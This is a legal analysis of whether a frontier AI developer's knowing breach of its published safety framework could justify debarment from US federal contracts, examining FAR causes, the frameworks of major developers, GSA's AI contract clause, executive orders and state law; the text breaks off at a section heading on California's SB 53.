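# Whether breaking a voluntary AI safety framework can be cause for debarment from US federal contracts

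## The basics of federal debarment and AI safety frameworks

Debarment excludes a company from new US federal contracts for a set period. Section 9.406-2 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rules for how federal agencies buy goods and services, lists the causes for which an agency may debar a company. Several developers of the most capable AI models sell to these agencies and have also published safety frameworks, policies that commit them to testing their models for severe risks and putting safeguards in place before release. The question is whether a developer that breaks its own framework gives the government cause to debar it.

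Suppose a developer with federal contracts has a framework that promises a named safeguard before the release of any model above a stated risk threshold. For example, it might promise a filter against requests for help with biological weapons on any model that could give a novice real help in making one. The company's own tests show that a new model exceeds the threshold. Its executives know this and release the model without the filter.

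The case covers only a developer that knows it is breaking its promise, not one that misread a test result or believed in good faith that the filter was running. It leaves open whether a contract repeats the promise, whether a state law enforces it, and whether the company told an agency that it was keeping the promise. The legal answer depends mostly on those facts.

### Safety frameworks

Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. Their commitments differ considerably but are usually conditional. The developer picks a few kinds of severe harm, such as biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and describes a level of capability at which a model would seriously add to the danger. It then explains how it will test for that level and which safeguards it will apply to a model that reaches it.

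These frameworks are voluntary in that no federal statute requires a developer to have one or follow it. The company drafts the text, chooses the thresholds, judges whether a model has crossed them and can amend the document later. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, does require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, although the developer still writes most of the promises. In federal purchasing, a framework has no legal force of its own.

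A safety framework covers the developer's own conduct. It is easy to confuse with a usage policy, which contains the developer's rules on what customers may do with its models. A dispute between a developer and an agency over a usage policy therefore concerns the agency's conduct as a buyer.

### What debarment does

Under the FAR's *Subpart 9.4* (2026), each agency's suspending and debarring official ("debarring official") decides whether to debar a company. If more than one agency has an interest in the same company, an interagency committee decides which one leads. The official sends the company a notice of proposed debarment that states the reasons and the cause relied on, and the company then has 30 days to submit information and argument against the proposal.

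Under FAR 9.405, agencies may not award contracts to a company once an official has proposed it for debarment, unless the agency head finds a compelling reason to do so. A developer in the test case could therefore lose access to new federal work on the day of the notice, before it had responded. To avoid this, the official can first send a "pre-notice letter", which does not exclude the company. If the government needs immediate protection, the official can also suspend a company during an investigation or legal proceeding, on the lower standard of "adequate evidence".

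Debarment by one agency applies across the whole executive branch. It covers every division of the company unless the debarring official limits it, and the official can extend it to affiliates after naming them and giving them a chance to respond. It also bars the company from federal grants, loans and similar arrangements, because the separate rules for those exclude companies debarred under the FAR. Debarment should generally not last more than three years.

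Debarment restricts existing contracts less than new ones. Agencies may let existing contracts continue, but they may not add new work, exercise options or place orders under the standing schedule contracts from which many agencies buy unless they make a written finding of compelling reasons. A developer that earned most of its federal revenue from such orders would lose revenue quickly even if no agency terminated a contract.

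Other federal contractors may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, but this rule exempts commercially available off-the-shelf items. A reseller that passed on a debarred developer's standard model without modification would presumably claim the exemption. Subpart 9.4 does not specify whether access to a model hosted on the developer's own servers counts as an "item" in this sense.

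Under FAR 9.402, agencies may debar a contractor only "for the Government's protection and not for purposes of punishment", and only for the causes in the subpart. A debarring official therefore could not exclude a developer just because the official thought its conduct disgraceful, or just to frighten other developers into keeping their promises. The official would need a reason to think that dealing with the company now puts the government at risk. The FAR treats this as a question of "present responsibility", meaning whether the government can trust the contractor with its business today.

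### The causes and the proof each one needs

The list in the FAR's *9.406-2 Causes for debarment* (2026) falls into three families, lettered (a), (b) and (c).

Paragraph (a) applies once a court has resolved a case. It covers convictions and civil judgments for fraud in obtaining or performing a public contract, for antitrust violations in bidding, and for dishonest acts such as bribery, falsifying records and making false statements. It also covers any other offense that indicates a lack of business integrity or honesty and "seriously and directly" affects present responsibility. A conviction includes a plea of no contest. A FAR "civil judgment" includes a settlement that creates civil liability for the alleged wrong, so a developer that settles a lawsuit before trial may still fall under paragraph (a).

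Under paragraph (b), the official may act without a court ruling, on a preponderance of the evidence, meaning proof that a fact is more likely true than not. The cause most relevant to AI developers is a violation of a government contract "so serious as to justify debarment", for which the FAR gives willful failure to perform as an example. Another is a company principal's knowing failure to disclose credible evidence of certain crimes, false claims or significant overpayments connected with a government contract. The remaining causes in (b)(1) are narrow: drug-free workplace violations, false "Made in America" labels, unfair trade practices, overdue federal taxes and false certifications about arms control. Paragraph (b)(2) instead relies on a finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General that the company has broken immigration rules on employment, and the company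 cannot contest that finding in the debarment proceeding.

Paragraph (c) is the catch-all, permitting debarment for "any other cause of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects present responsibility. It contains no standard of proof, but FAR 9.406-3(d)(3) requires a preponderance of the evidence in every case not based on a conviction or civil judgment.

| Cause | What it covers | What the official needs |
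|---|---|---|
| (a) | Fraud, false statements and other dishonesty that a court has dealt with | The conviction or civil judgment |
| (b)(1) | Listed conduct, including serious violation of a government contract | A preponderance of the evidence |
| (b)(2) | Violation of immigration rules on employment | A finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General |
| (c) | Any other cause that is serious or compelling enough | A preponderance of the evidence, and a judgment that the cause affects present responsibility |

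The difficulty in the test case is fitting the conduct to a listed cause. The standard of proof is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because the company's test results and release records would show what it knew and did, and "more likely than not" is a modest threshold. But none of the listed causes mentions AI, the safety of a contractor's products, or a company's failure to follow its own policies. There is also no cause for breaking regulatory law in general. The drafters instead named particular bodies of law, such as the tax, immigration and drug-free workplace rules. A violation of some other regulatory statute has to qualify another way, for instance by leading to a judgment under (a) or being grave enough for (c).

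An "unfair trade practice" is a cause for debarment under (b)(1), but the FAR limits the term to three acts: certain import violations determined by the International Trade Commission, breaches of certain export control agreements, and knowingly false statements in certifications of foreign content. Breaking a safety promise is not among them, even though a company that publicly promises a safeguard and then omits it might well be accused of an unfair or deceptive trade practice in the ordinary consumer-law sense.

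The rule that only listed causes count is also fairly loose, because the list includes "any other cause". The official must still identify the cause in the notice and, if relying on this catch-all, be able to explain why the conduct bears on the company's trustworthiness as a contractor. Stating that the company broke its framework would not be enough to explain this. A proven cause permits debarment but does not require it, and the official then weighs factors such as the company's internal controls and any corrective steps it has taken.

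### Who counts as a contractor

Debarment applies to contractors, but a developer that has never signed a contract with the government will often still count as one. Under FAR 9.403, a contractor is any legal entity that directly or indirectly submits offers for or receives a government contract or a subcontract under one. The definition also covers an entity that "reasonably may be expected to" do so, and one that does business with the government as another contractor's agent or representative.

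A developer can be a contractor for the purposes of debarment without selling its model to an agency itself. A cloud provider, software reseller or systems integrator may hold the government contract and supply the model as part of a larger product. If the developer's agreement with that company is a subcontract under the government contract, the developer is a contractor. If the agreement is looser, such as a general commercial license signed before there was any federal customer, the developer's status is more open to dispute. Even then, the words "reasonably may be expected to" in the definition of "contractor" would probably cover a developer that markets its models to agencies or has bid for federal work before.

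Federal purchasing rules already address AI supply chains that include subcontractors. On September 28, 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, issued a contract clause for systems that handle government data directly and have a large language model as a material feature. According to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause applies to new solicitations from October 19, 2026 and requires suppliers of these systems to oversee their subcontractors.

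The definition of a contractor excludes a developer with no federal sales, no partners that sell its models to agencies and no realistic prospect of either, and debarment would have little effect on such a developer. The answer is less clear for a developer that releases a model's weights for anyone to download. An agency supplier may build on those weights with no agreement beyond the public license, but that alone probably does not make the developer a contractor. The test case assumes a company that holds federal contracts, so this question does not arise.

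### Which text is in force

Two versions of the debarment rules are in circulation. One is the codified FAR, the official regulation, whose current edition took effect on March 13, 2026. Its debarment procedures reflect a Federal Register final rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation Improving Consistency Between Procurement and Nonprocurement* (2025), which took effect on January 17, 2025, and, among other things, allowed agencies to send debarment notices by email.

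The other version comes from the "Revolutionary FAR Overhaul", a rewrite of the whole regulation under a 2025 executive order. The FAR Council, the body that writes the FAR, began posting new model text part by part that year. Agencies apply the text through class deviations, which are formal permissions to depart from the codified rules for a whole class of contracts. Virtually all federal agencies have adopted these deviations, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026). A debarring official today is therefore probably working from the overhaul text, although the codified text remains in place.

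The FAR is being permanently revised. Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul* reports that the Council proposed formal rules for 20 parts of the FAR on June 23, 2026. The Council did not propose rules for Part 9, which contains the debarment rules, until September 18 (FAR Case 2026-011), with comments due by October 19. The National Law Review's *RFO Round Two* (2026) counts eight of twelve planned proposals released by September 18. The September documents gave no date for final rules, and on November 9 an official of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) described the overhaul as "in the middle of being completed", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* (2026). The list of causes for debarment may also be reconsidered more often in future, since OMB (2026) describes a review of the rules, with public input, at least every four years.

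Which version an official uses makes no difference to the test case. The overhaul text of the FAR repeats word for word the cause for serious contract violations, the catch-all, and paragraph (a). It also corrects a cross-reference in section 9.406-1. The codified version cites 9.406-3 for the causes, but that section contains the procedures, so the overhaul text cites 9.406-2 instead. Wiley describes the September changes to the debarment subpart as mostly renumbering and minor rewording.

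The two lists of causes differ, however. The overhaul text raises the threshold for overdue taxes from $10,000 to $15,000. It also adds to paragraph (b)(1) failure to comply with a new contract clause, 52.222-90, on what it calls "DEI discrimination" (diversity, equity and inclusion) by federal contractors. *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* notes that the September proposal would make this cause permanent. Neither version of the FAR includes a similar cause for AI safety, but the addition is a recent example of the Council writing a contract clause and making noncompliance with it a cause for debarment in itself, with no need to show that the violation was especially serious.

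## What a framework promises and what counts as breaking it

To debar a developer for breaking its framework, an official first has to identify the promise it broke. Frameworks mix firm promises, conditional promises and goals, and "we will" can introduce any of them. Developers also revise their frameworks often, so the official has to establish which version applied on the day of the model's release.

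### What the developers promise

The most definite commitments in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; version 3.4, effective July 8) concern procedure. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report, which describes the dangers its models pose and its measures against them, "every 3-6 months". It also promises to investigate staff reports of noncompliance and to commission an outside check of its procedures about once a year. If seven months passed without a Risk Report, Anthropic would have broken its policy, and anyone could prove it from the publication dates.

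Anthropic's commitments on safeguards are less clear. The closest match to the test case's promise is in a table of planned measures. For models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its existing protections. These include classifiers (filters that screen requests and answers) at least as robust as the first ones it deployed. Releasing such a model with no filter would seem to break this promise. However, a footnote describes that part of the table as an overview of commitments found elsewhere, "not as indicating any separate or additional plans".

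One of those other commitments is in the rules for Risk Reports. When a report describes a safeguard, Anthropic will either keep its practice in line with the description or "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations", generally in a later report. Anthropic could therefore drop a filter and still comply if it disclosed the change and, for a lasting change, made "a strong attempt" to ensure that the risk did not significantly increase. The next report might not be due until months after a release, so an official might have to wait that long to learn whether Anthropic had broken this commitment.

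Anthropic's promise to delay dangerous models is conditional. It applies to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment "as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. A similar promise applies if all relevant competitors have strong safety measures. To prove a breach, an official would need evidence of what Anthropic knew and believed about other companies, and Anthropic expects it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold.

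OpenAI's main commitment is closer to the test case because it also requires safeguards before release once a model reaches a risk threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of dangerous capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model that it rates "high" risk in any of these areas until it has implemented safeguards, as Fortune (2026) reported in February.

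OpenAI has left itself more discretion over how good the safeguards must be. They have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a standard the company said it had strengthened in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A commentary on that update, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism would matter a good deal if the developer had installed a weak filter and called it sufficient, but it matters less in the test case, where the developer omits the safeguard altogether.

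The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race*.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) is a set of protocols that "aims to address" severe risks. On its website, Google DeepMind promises to prepare plans so that "severe risks are mitigated" when a model reaches a listed level of capability, and to involve outside parties "where required or appropriate". The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that the new version also has an earlier set of thresholds, which trigger a "proportionate" assessment and mitigation process. It also raises the security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protections against insiders and well-resourced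 non-state groups to an existing scale from the research organization RAND. An official could probably measure Google's conduct against the security standard more easily than against the word "proportionate".

All three companies expect to change their frameworks. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. Anthropic must publish the new version "prior to or on its effective date" and record what changed. It has issued nine versions since September 2023, five of them in 2026. Google DeepMind has issued four since May 2024 and says it will "continue to develop" its framework. OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging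 Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Revising frameworks is common across the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve published frameworks and notes that developers may update such policies as they learn more about the risks.

A company's best-known document may also not be the one a regulator would enforce. Anthropic covers compliance with California's SB 53 in separate documents, and OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit that law and the European Union's code of practice. An official would have to cite the document that contains the broken promise, and a promise in one document may be missing from another.

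### Breach, amendment, discretion and accident

A developer that releases a dangerous model without a filter has broken its framework if the version in force that day required the filter and allowed no exception. It has not broken the framework if it had already removed the requirement or properly used an exception in the text. Nor has a developer broken its framework if it installed the promised filter and someone got around it.

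Some breaches of commitments in force are trivial. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public history of its policy, including an October 2024 review of the first year. The company found a few cases in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements. It finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ended, and some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. They were still breaches in the ordinary sense, but it is hard to imagine an official debarring a company over a three-day delay. The missing filter in the test case is much more serious because the framework exists to provide that protection, and the executives know it is missing.

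After the late evaluations, Anthropic extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six. A four-month gap would have broken the earlier version of the policy but complied with the new one.

Anthropic made a much larger amendment on February 24, 2026. Under the original policy, it had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research organization. The October 2024 version kept a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that general pledge with the narrower promises about competitors described above.

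Anthropic said the change responded to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections moved ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might be less safe. The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" on its own. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it may still pause in other circumstances if it thinks it should.

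The obvious objection is that people relied on the earlier pledge because it appeared to be unconditional, and that a company which drops such a pledge when it becomes inconvenient has broken faith with them. Anthropic's answer is that it always meant the policy to be a "living document", and GovAI lists regular updating among the commitments in the original version. For the question of breach, I think Anthropic has the better of this argument: a company that changes its framework by the procedure in the framework has not violated it. <br>

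## When the framework is a term of a government contract

A violation of a government contract or subcontract is a cause for debarment under FAR 9.406-2(b)(1)(i) if it is serious enough, although breaking a safety framework is not itself a listed cause. The FAR's examples of serious violations are willful failure to perform and a history of failing to perform or of performing badly.

This cause applies only if the framework's promise is in the contract. On the facts so far, the test case does not meet that condition. The developer holds federal contracts and has broken its framework, but there is no evidence that it ever promised an agency to follow the framework. A typical contract might require it to give 10,000 employees access to a model, keep the service running and protect the agency's data. The developer could do all of that and still release a dangerous model to the public without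 a filter, and it would not have violated any term of the contract.

### What the official would have to prove

If the promise is in a contract, the official has to show that the contract binds the developer itself. This is simple if the developer sells directly to the agency, but if a reseller holds the contract, the promise may bind only the reseller. *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a draft contract clause that the purchasing agency GSA published in March 2026, would have made contractors answerable for the conduct of any company whose AI system they supplied, even one that was not a subcontractor. Under that clause, the reseller and not the developer would have been in breach if the developer had removed a filter that the contract required.

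Resellers and platform companies dislike this arrangement. The data company Palantir told GSA that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything a third party's model does (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The arrangement is also a drawback for debarment, because it gives the official a cause against the reseller rather than the developer. The cause covers subcontracts as well as contracts, so an agency could avoid the problem by requiring the reseller to put the promise in its agreement with the developer.

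The contract term also has to cover the developer's conduct. A framework usually covers every release of a model, but a contract may cover only the version the agency uses. If the developer kept a filter required by its framework on the agency's version but left it off the public one, it would break the framework without breaching the contract. An agency that cared about public releases would need a term that covered them, and many agencies would have little reason to ask for one when buying an office assistant.

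The official must then show that the violation was serious, most obviously by proving that it was willful. Section 9.406-2 does not define "willful". The word ordinarily means intentional rather than careless, but that leaves open what the company must have intended. On a loose reading, it is enough that the executives left out the filter on purpose, as they did in the test case. On a stricter reading, they must also have known that leaving it out would violate a government contract. Whether they knew is less certain, because the people who approve a model's release may never have read the agreements that the company's federal sales team signed.

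An agency could remove most of this doubt by writing to the developer, quoting the term and asking it to restore the filter. A developer that received the letter and still did not restore the filter could hardly claim that it did not know about its obligation.

The developer might instead say that it read the term differently, for example that it thought monitoring accounts for suspicious activity counted as the promised safeguard. If that reading was reasonable and the developer really held it, the disagreement looks like an ordinary contract dispute, and agencies have many of those without debarring the contractor. This defense is easier to make when the framework is vague, and would be difficult if the framework named a filter that the developer never installed.

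The violation does not have to be willful, because the FAR lists willful violations only as an example of serious ones. Gross carelessness about a biological weapons safeguard might be serious enough. The official could also rely on a pattern, such as three releases in a row without the tests the contract required, even if no single lapse would justify debarment. But a willful violation of a minor term, such as knowingly delivering a safety report two days late, would probably not be enough.

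If the promise were in the contract, the main dispute in the test case would probably be how serious the breach was. The developer could argue that the agency received a working model and lost almost nothing it had paid for. The official could answer that the agency had bargained for the safeguard, and that a company that knowingly ignores one safety term may ignore others. This answer is more persuasive if the agency uses the model for sensitive work or negotiated the term specifically, and less so if the term was in an attachment that neither side had discussed.

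### How the promise could enter a contract

The surest method is an express clause, such as a promise by the contractor not to provide or release any model above a specified risk threshold without a specified safeguard. The clause does not need to mention the framework, because the promise is itself a contract term and remains one if the developer rewrites its policy.

A contract can also incorporate the framework by reference, which means adopting it without reprinting its text. Federal contracts routinely do this with the government's own clauses. AT&T's *EIS Section I Contract Clauses*, from a federal telecommunications contract, contains the standard wording, under which the listed clauses apply "with the same force and effect as if they were given in full text". This wording works because the contract lists the clauses and plainly states their effect. An agency could adopt a safety framework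 in the same way by giving its title, version and date and stating that the developer must comply with it.

A general reference to company policy may not be enough to make the framework a contract term. Under ordinary contract principles, an outside document becomes part of a contract only if the contract identifies it clearly and shows that the parties meant to adopt it. A statement that "the contractor maintains a responsible AI program consistent with its published policies" probably fails both tests. It does not identify which of the developer's several policies it refers to, and it reads more like a description of the company than a promise to the agency.

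Even a clear reference incorporates only what the framework contains. If the framework lets the developer relax a safeguard when a competitor releases a similar model, the contract includes that exception too. And if the contract adopts the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer could delete the filter requirement the day before the release and not be in breach. Specifying the version in force on the date of the award would prevent this. Developers would probably resist that, since they revise their frameworks often and would not want to follow a different version for each customer.

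The promise could also come from the developer's proposal. A company competing for a contract often describes how it tests and protects its models, and the agency may make the winning proposal part of the award. Whether the description then creates an obligation depends on its wording. "We will apply a biological weapons filter to every model above our threshold" is a promise, while "our models undergo rigorous safety testing" is closer to advertising. If the agency leaves the proposal out of the award, the statement is not a contract term, although it may still matter if it was false.

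Finally, an agency could ask the developer to certify that it complies with its framework. A certification mainly covers the day the company signs it. A developer that truthfully certified its compliance in March and released the unfiltered model in June would not have violated the certification, unless the contract also required it to remain in compliance or renew the statement. A certification that the company knew to be false, however, may amount to fraud.

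### What GSA's AI clause requires

The closest thing to a standard federal contract term on AI is GSA's clause 552.239-7001, which GSA has revised twice. After industry objected strongly to the March draft, GSA published a narrower version for comment on June 17. It issued the final clause in September, with a formal rulemaking to follow. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause took effect in October and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. GSA planned to add it to the schedule contracts in a November 6 update, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

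Most of the clause concerns the government's data. Contractors may not train models on that data without express authorization, must keep it separate from other customers' data and must generally delete it when the contract ends. The clause also covers foreign control of models and the accuracy of their answers. It does not appear to require a developer to have or follow a safety framework, so the developer in the test case would not violate the clause merely by breaking its framework.

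It could, however, violate a duty to give notice. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that decreases a model's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". If an agency had been using a model with a biological weapons filter and the developer replaced that model with the new, unfiltered one, the developer would have to report the change. Failing to do so would violate the contract even though the contract never mentioned the developer's framework.

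This duty only partly overlaps with the framework. The clause compares a model's guardrails with those the agency had before, whereas a framework ties them to how dangerous the model is. A developer could move an agency to a far more capable model but keep the same modest filter. Its framework might require a stronger filter at that level of capability, but the guardrails would not have decreased, so the developer might have nothing to report. The clause also would not obviously require notice if the developer weakened only the version it sold to the public. A developer that sent prompt and accurate notice would have met the duty, no matter how reckless the change was.

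The clause makes a concealed violation easier to prove, because a contractor that learns of a material violation of it must notify the contracting officer within 72 hours. If the developer's executives discussed the missing notice and decided not to send it, they would break this second duty too, and the record of their discussion would be good evidence that they acted willfully. One late notice would seldom justify debarment, but deliberately hiding the removal of a biological weapons filter from an agency that was using the model might justify it.

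The clause requires contractors to pass its terms on to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy or operate the model, but only if the subcontractor handles government data. A developer that sells through a reseller would therefore normally be covered if it runs the model on its own servers, because it receives the agency's prompts. It may not be covered if it gives the model to a cloud company and never sees a prompt. The chipmaker Nvidia had argued to GSA over the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

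The government also has milder remedies. It may run its own automated tests of a model, including for safety, and suspend its use at any time. An agency that discovered the missing filter could stop using the model immediately and consider debarment later.

### When keeping a safeguard could be the breach

Agencies may also want fewer restrictions than a framework imposes. The March draft of GSA's clause gave the government a license to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's "discretionary policies". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said the draft would make AI tools less safe by forcing them to respond "regardless of the risks", MeriTalk reported.

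Under that wording, the filter in the test case could have put a developer in breach by working as intended. If it blocked a lawful question from an agency scientist studying defenses against a pathogen, the developer would have had to choose between its contract and its framework. The draft did not require developers to retrain a model or change its weights, so a refusal that came from the model's training would arguably not have been a breach. But frameworks rely heavily on the layer around the model: filters, system prompts (standing instructions to the model) and restrictions on use. The law firm Baker Botts (2026) read the ban as aimed at that layer.

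The draft left some room to avoid the conflict. It allowed an agency and a contractor to revise the relevant paragraph for a particular order, so an agency could have agreed to keep the filter. A developer might also have argued that its framework was no longer a "discretionary" policy once California law required the company to follow it. Still, the default favored the government. Baker Botts described the terms as take-it-or-leave-it for companies on GSA's schedules, which would have had 60 days to accept them or lose access.

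According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), GSA's revised June draft replaced the broad license with one limited to the purposes of the contract and the model's commercially available features. This helps a developer whose commercial product includes the filter, because the agency is buying a filtered product. The developer would be in a much weaker position under a contract that still contained the March ban on refusals.

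The final clause still overrides a contractor's conflicting policies and commercial terms. It has an exception for "applicable law, regulation, or mandatory Government contract clauses", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Unless that exception applied, GSA's clause would presumably override a safety framework attached to the contract wherever the two conflicted. Most framework promises would not conflict with the clause. For example, filtering the public version of a model or testing a model before release takes nothing away from an agency.

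If a contract did prohibit a filter and the developer deliberately kept the filter, the developer would have willfully failed to perform. Read literally, the FAR's example of a serious violation would cover a company that kept its safety promise as well as one that broke it. To debar the company, the official would still have to decide that the violation was serious enough. That would be difficult to show if the company had openly told the agency what it was doing and why, and easier if it had secretly limited a system the agency depended on. A developer can avoid the problem by refusing the term before it signs.

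Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a refusal of this kind. Anthropic held a $200 million Pentagon contract and, in negotiations, refused to let its model Claude be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful use". On February 27, 2026, President Trump directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk (National Law Review, 2026). GSA also removed Anthropic from its schedule contracts, according to Baker Botts. Anthropic sued in March, arguing that the designation and the ban were unlawful.

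These were restrictions on usage, so writing them into a contract would have bound the Pentagon. If the Pentagon had then used Claude for mass surveillance, it would have breached the contract, which would not have been cause to debar the developer. The episode still shows that a developer's own rules can become a subject of contract negotiation. An agency could likewise negotiate for a term that requires a developer to keep its safety promises.

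The government also did not announce a debarment. The National Law Review discussed a defense procurement statute, orders under a federal supply chain law, new legislation and a further executive order as possible legal bases for the ban. It said the defense statute probably did not fit, because Congress designed it mainly for foreign adversaries that might sabotage military systems, and it covers only certain defense purchases. The options did not include debarment under the FAR. The contract-violation cause for debarment would also have fit poorly, because rejecting a proposed term does not violate an existing one.

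### Agreements outside the FAR

Some federal agreements with technology companies are not FAR contracts. Agencies with special statutory authority, especially the Defense Department, can use flexible agreements called "other transactions", often for research and prototypes. News reports tend to call these contracts too, but the difference matters for debarment.

When the FAR Council revised the debarment rules in January 2025, commenters asked it to extend them to other transactions. The Council declined because these agreements are not subject to the FAR, as Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* (2025). A violation of an other transaction is therefore probably not a violation of a "Government contract" under 9.406-2(b)(1)(i). An official could argue that the ordinary meaning of "contract" covers any binding agreement with the government, but the Council's explanation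 makes that reading harder to defend.

The developer in the test case might have two agreements, a prototype agreement with the Defense Department, made as an other transaction, that requires the filter, and an ordinary contract for office software that does not mention it. The office software contract makes the developer a contractor whom an official can debar. But the promise to use the filter is in the prototype agreement, so the official would probably have to rely on the catch-all cause or on a false statement. If the prototype later led to a FAR contract that repeated the promise, an official could use the contract-violation cause for breaches of that contract.

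Grants come under the Nonprocurement Common Rule, which has its own procedures. For a developer, the most important difference is that a proposal to debar under the FAR excludes the company while the case is pending, but a proposal under the grant rules does not. Most commenters asked the Council to bring the FAR into line with the grant rules on this point. It refused, reasoning that procurement contracts and grants serve different purposes and sometimes carry different risks.

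### Adding the duty by executive order

A president can order agencies to include a safety term in nearly every contract, instead of negotiating it one contract at a time, and can make breaking it a cause for debarment. President Trump used this approach on March 26, 2026 for what Executive Order 14398 calls "racially discriminatory DEI activities". The order gave agencies 30 days to act, and GSA issued its implementing memo on April 20. The memo, *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (Koses, 2026), contains the new contract clause and the new cause for debarment described earlier, along with a matching cause for suspension.

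The clause shows how much such an order can change a contractor's obligations and legal risks. Contractors must agree to avoid the prohibited activities, open their records to the government and report subcontractors that may be violating the clause. They must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decisions to pay them, which makes it easier to bring a fraud case against a contractor that bills while out of compliance. GSA told its contracting officers to make every effort to add the clause to existing contracts by July 24. If a contractor refused, the officers were to consider whether the contract still met the agency's needs or whether to terminate it.

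A president who wanted to enforce safety frameworks could copy this design. The clause would require contractors to follow their published frameworks, and the FAR Council would add failure to comply with the clause to the list in 9.406-2(b)(1). That would settle the main difficulties in the test case, because the promise would be in the contract and the official would no longer have to prove that the violation was willful or especially serious to establish a cause for debarment. But the clause would need to address amendments, or a developer could escape it by rewriting its framework before each release. The clause would also give developers a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

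A more recent order ties debarment more loosely to a new duty. Executive Order 14438, which Trump signed on November 20, 2026, requires federal contractors to notify the White House and their contracting agencies immediately when Congress asks about their communications or work with the executive branch. Contractors must also follow instructions to withhold communications that the White House or the agency considers protected by executive privilege, the president's claimed right to keep certain deliberations confidential. Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) explains that agencies are to consider termination, suspension and debarment for contractors that do not comply.

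The National Law Review's *New Executive Order Sets Requirements for Federal Contractors Responding to Congress* (2026) points out that the penalties in this order apply only "consistent with applicable law". This matters because failing to notify the White House about a letter from Congress is not a listed cause for debarment. Unless the FAR Council adds one, as it did for the March order, an official would have to show a serious violation of a contract term or rely on the catch-all. OMB has not yet explained how agencies should apply the order.

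In MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*, three law firms agree that the order does not override Congress's power to issue subpoenas or hold people in contempt. Two of them questioned whether contractors could safely rely on an agency's claim of privilege when the president had not made the claim himself. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law at George Washington University, raised free-speech concerns, citing a 1996 Supreme Court decision that protects independent government contractors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Threatens Federal Contractors With 'Corporate Death Penalty'* (2026). No court had ruled on the order by late November.

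An order on safety frameworks would face a similar challenge. Executive Order 14438 rests partly on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act, which lets the president set purchasing policy to promote economy and efficiency. Baker Botts notes that three federal appeals courts have applied the "major questions" doctrine to presidential procurement orders. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive decides matters of great economic or political significance. A rule that developers must keep their safety promises about the models agencies buy is clearly connected to purchasing, since an agency needs to know that a product is as safe as its seller claims. The connection is weaker for models released only to the public, which are what most safety frameworks mainly address.

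## When a state law requires the developer to follow its framework

State law can apply to public releases that no federal contract covers, even if the developer has promised the government nothing. California's SB 53 is already in force, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. If the developer in the test case is large enough, releasing its model without the promised filter probably violates California's law. But the FAR does not list a violation of state law by itself as a cause for debarment, so an official would need a court case to end in an outcome that the FAR does list.

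### What SB 53 requires

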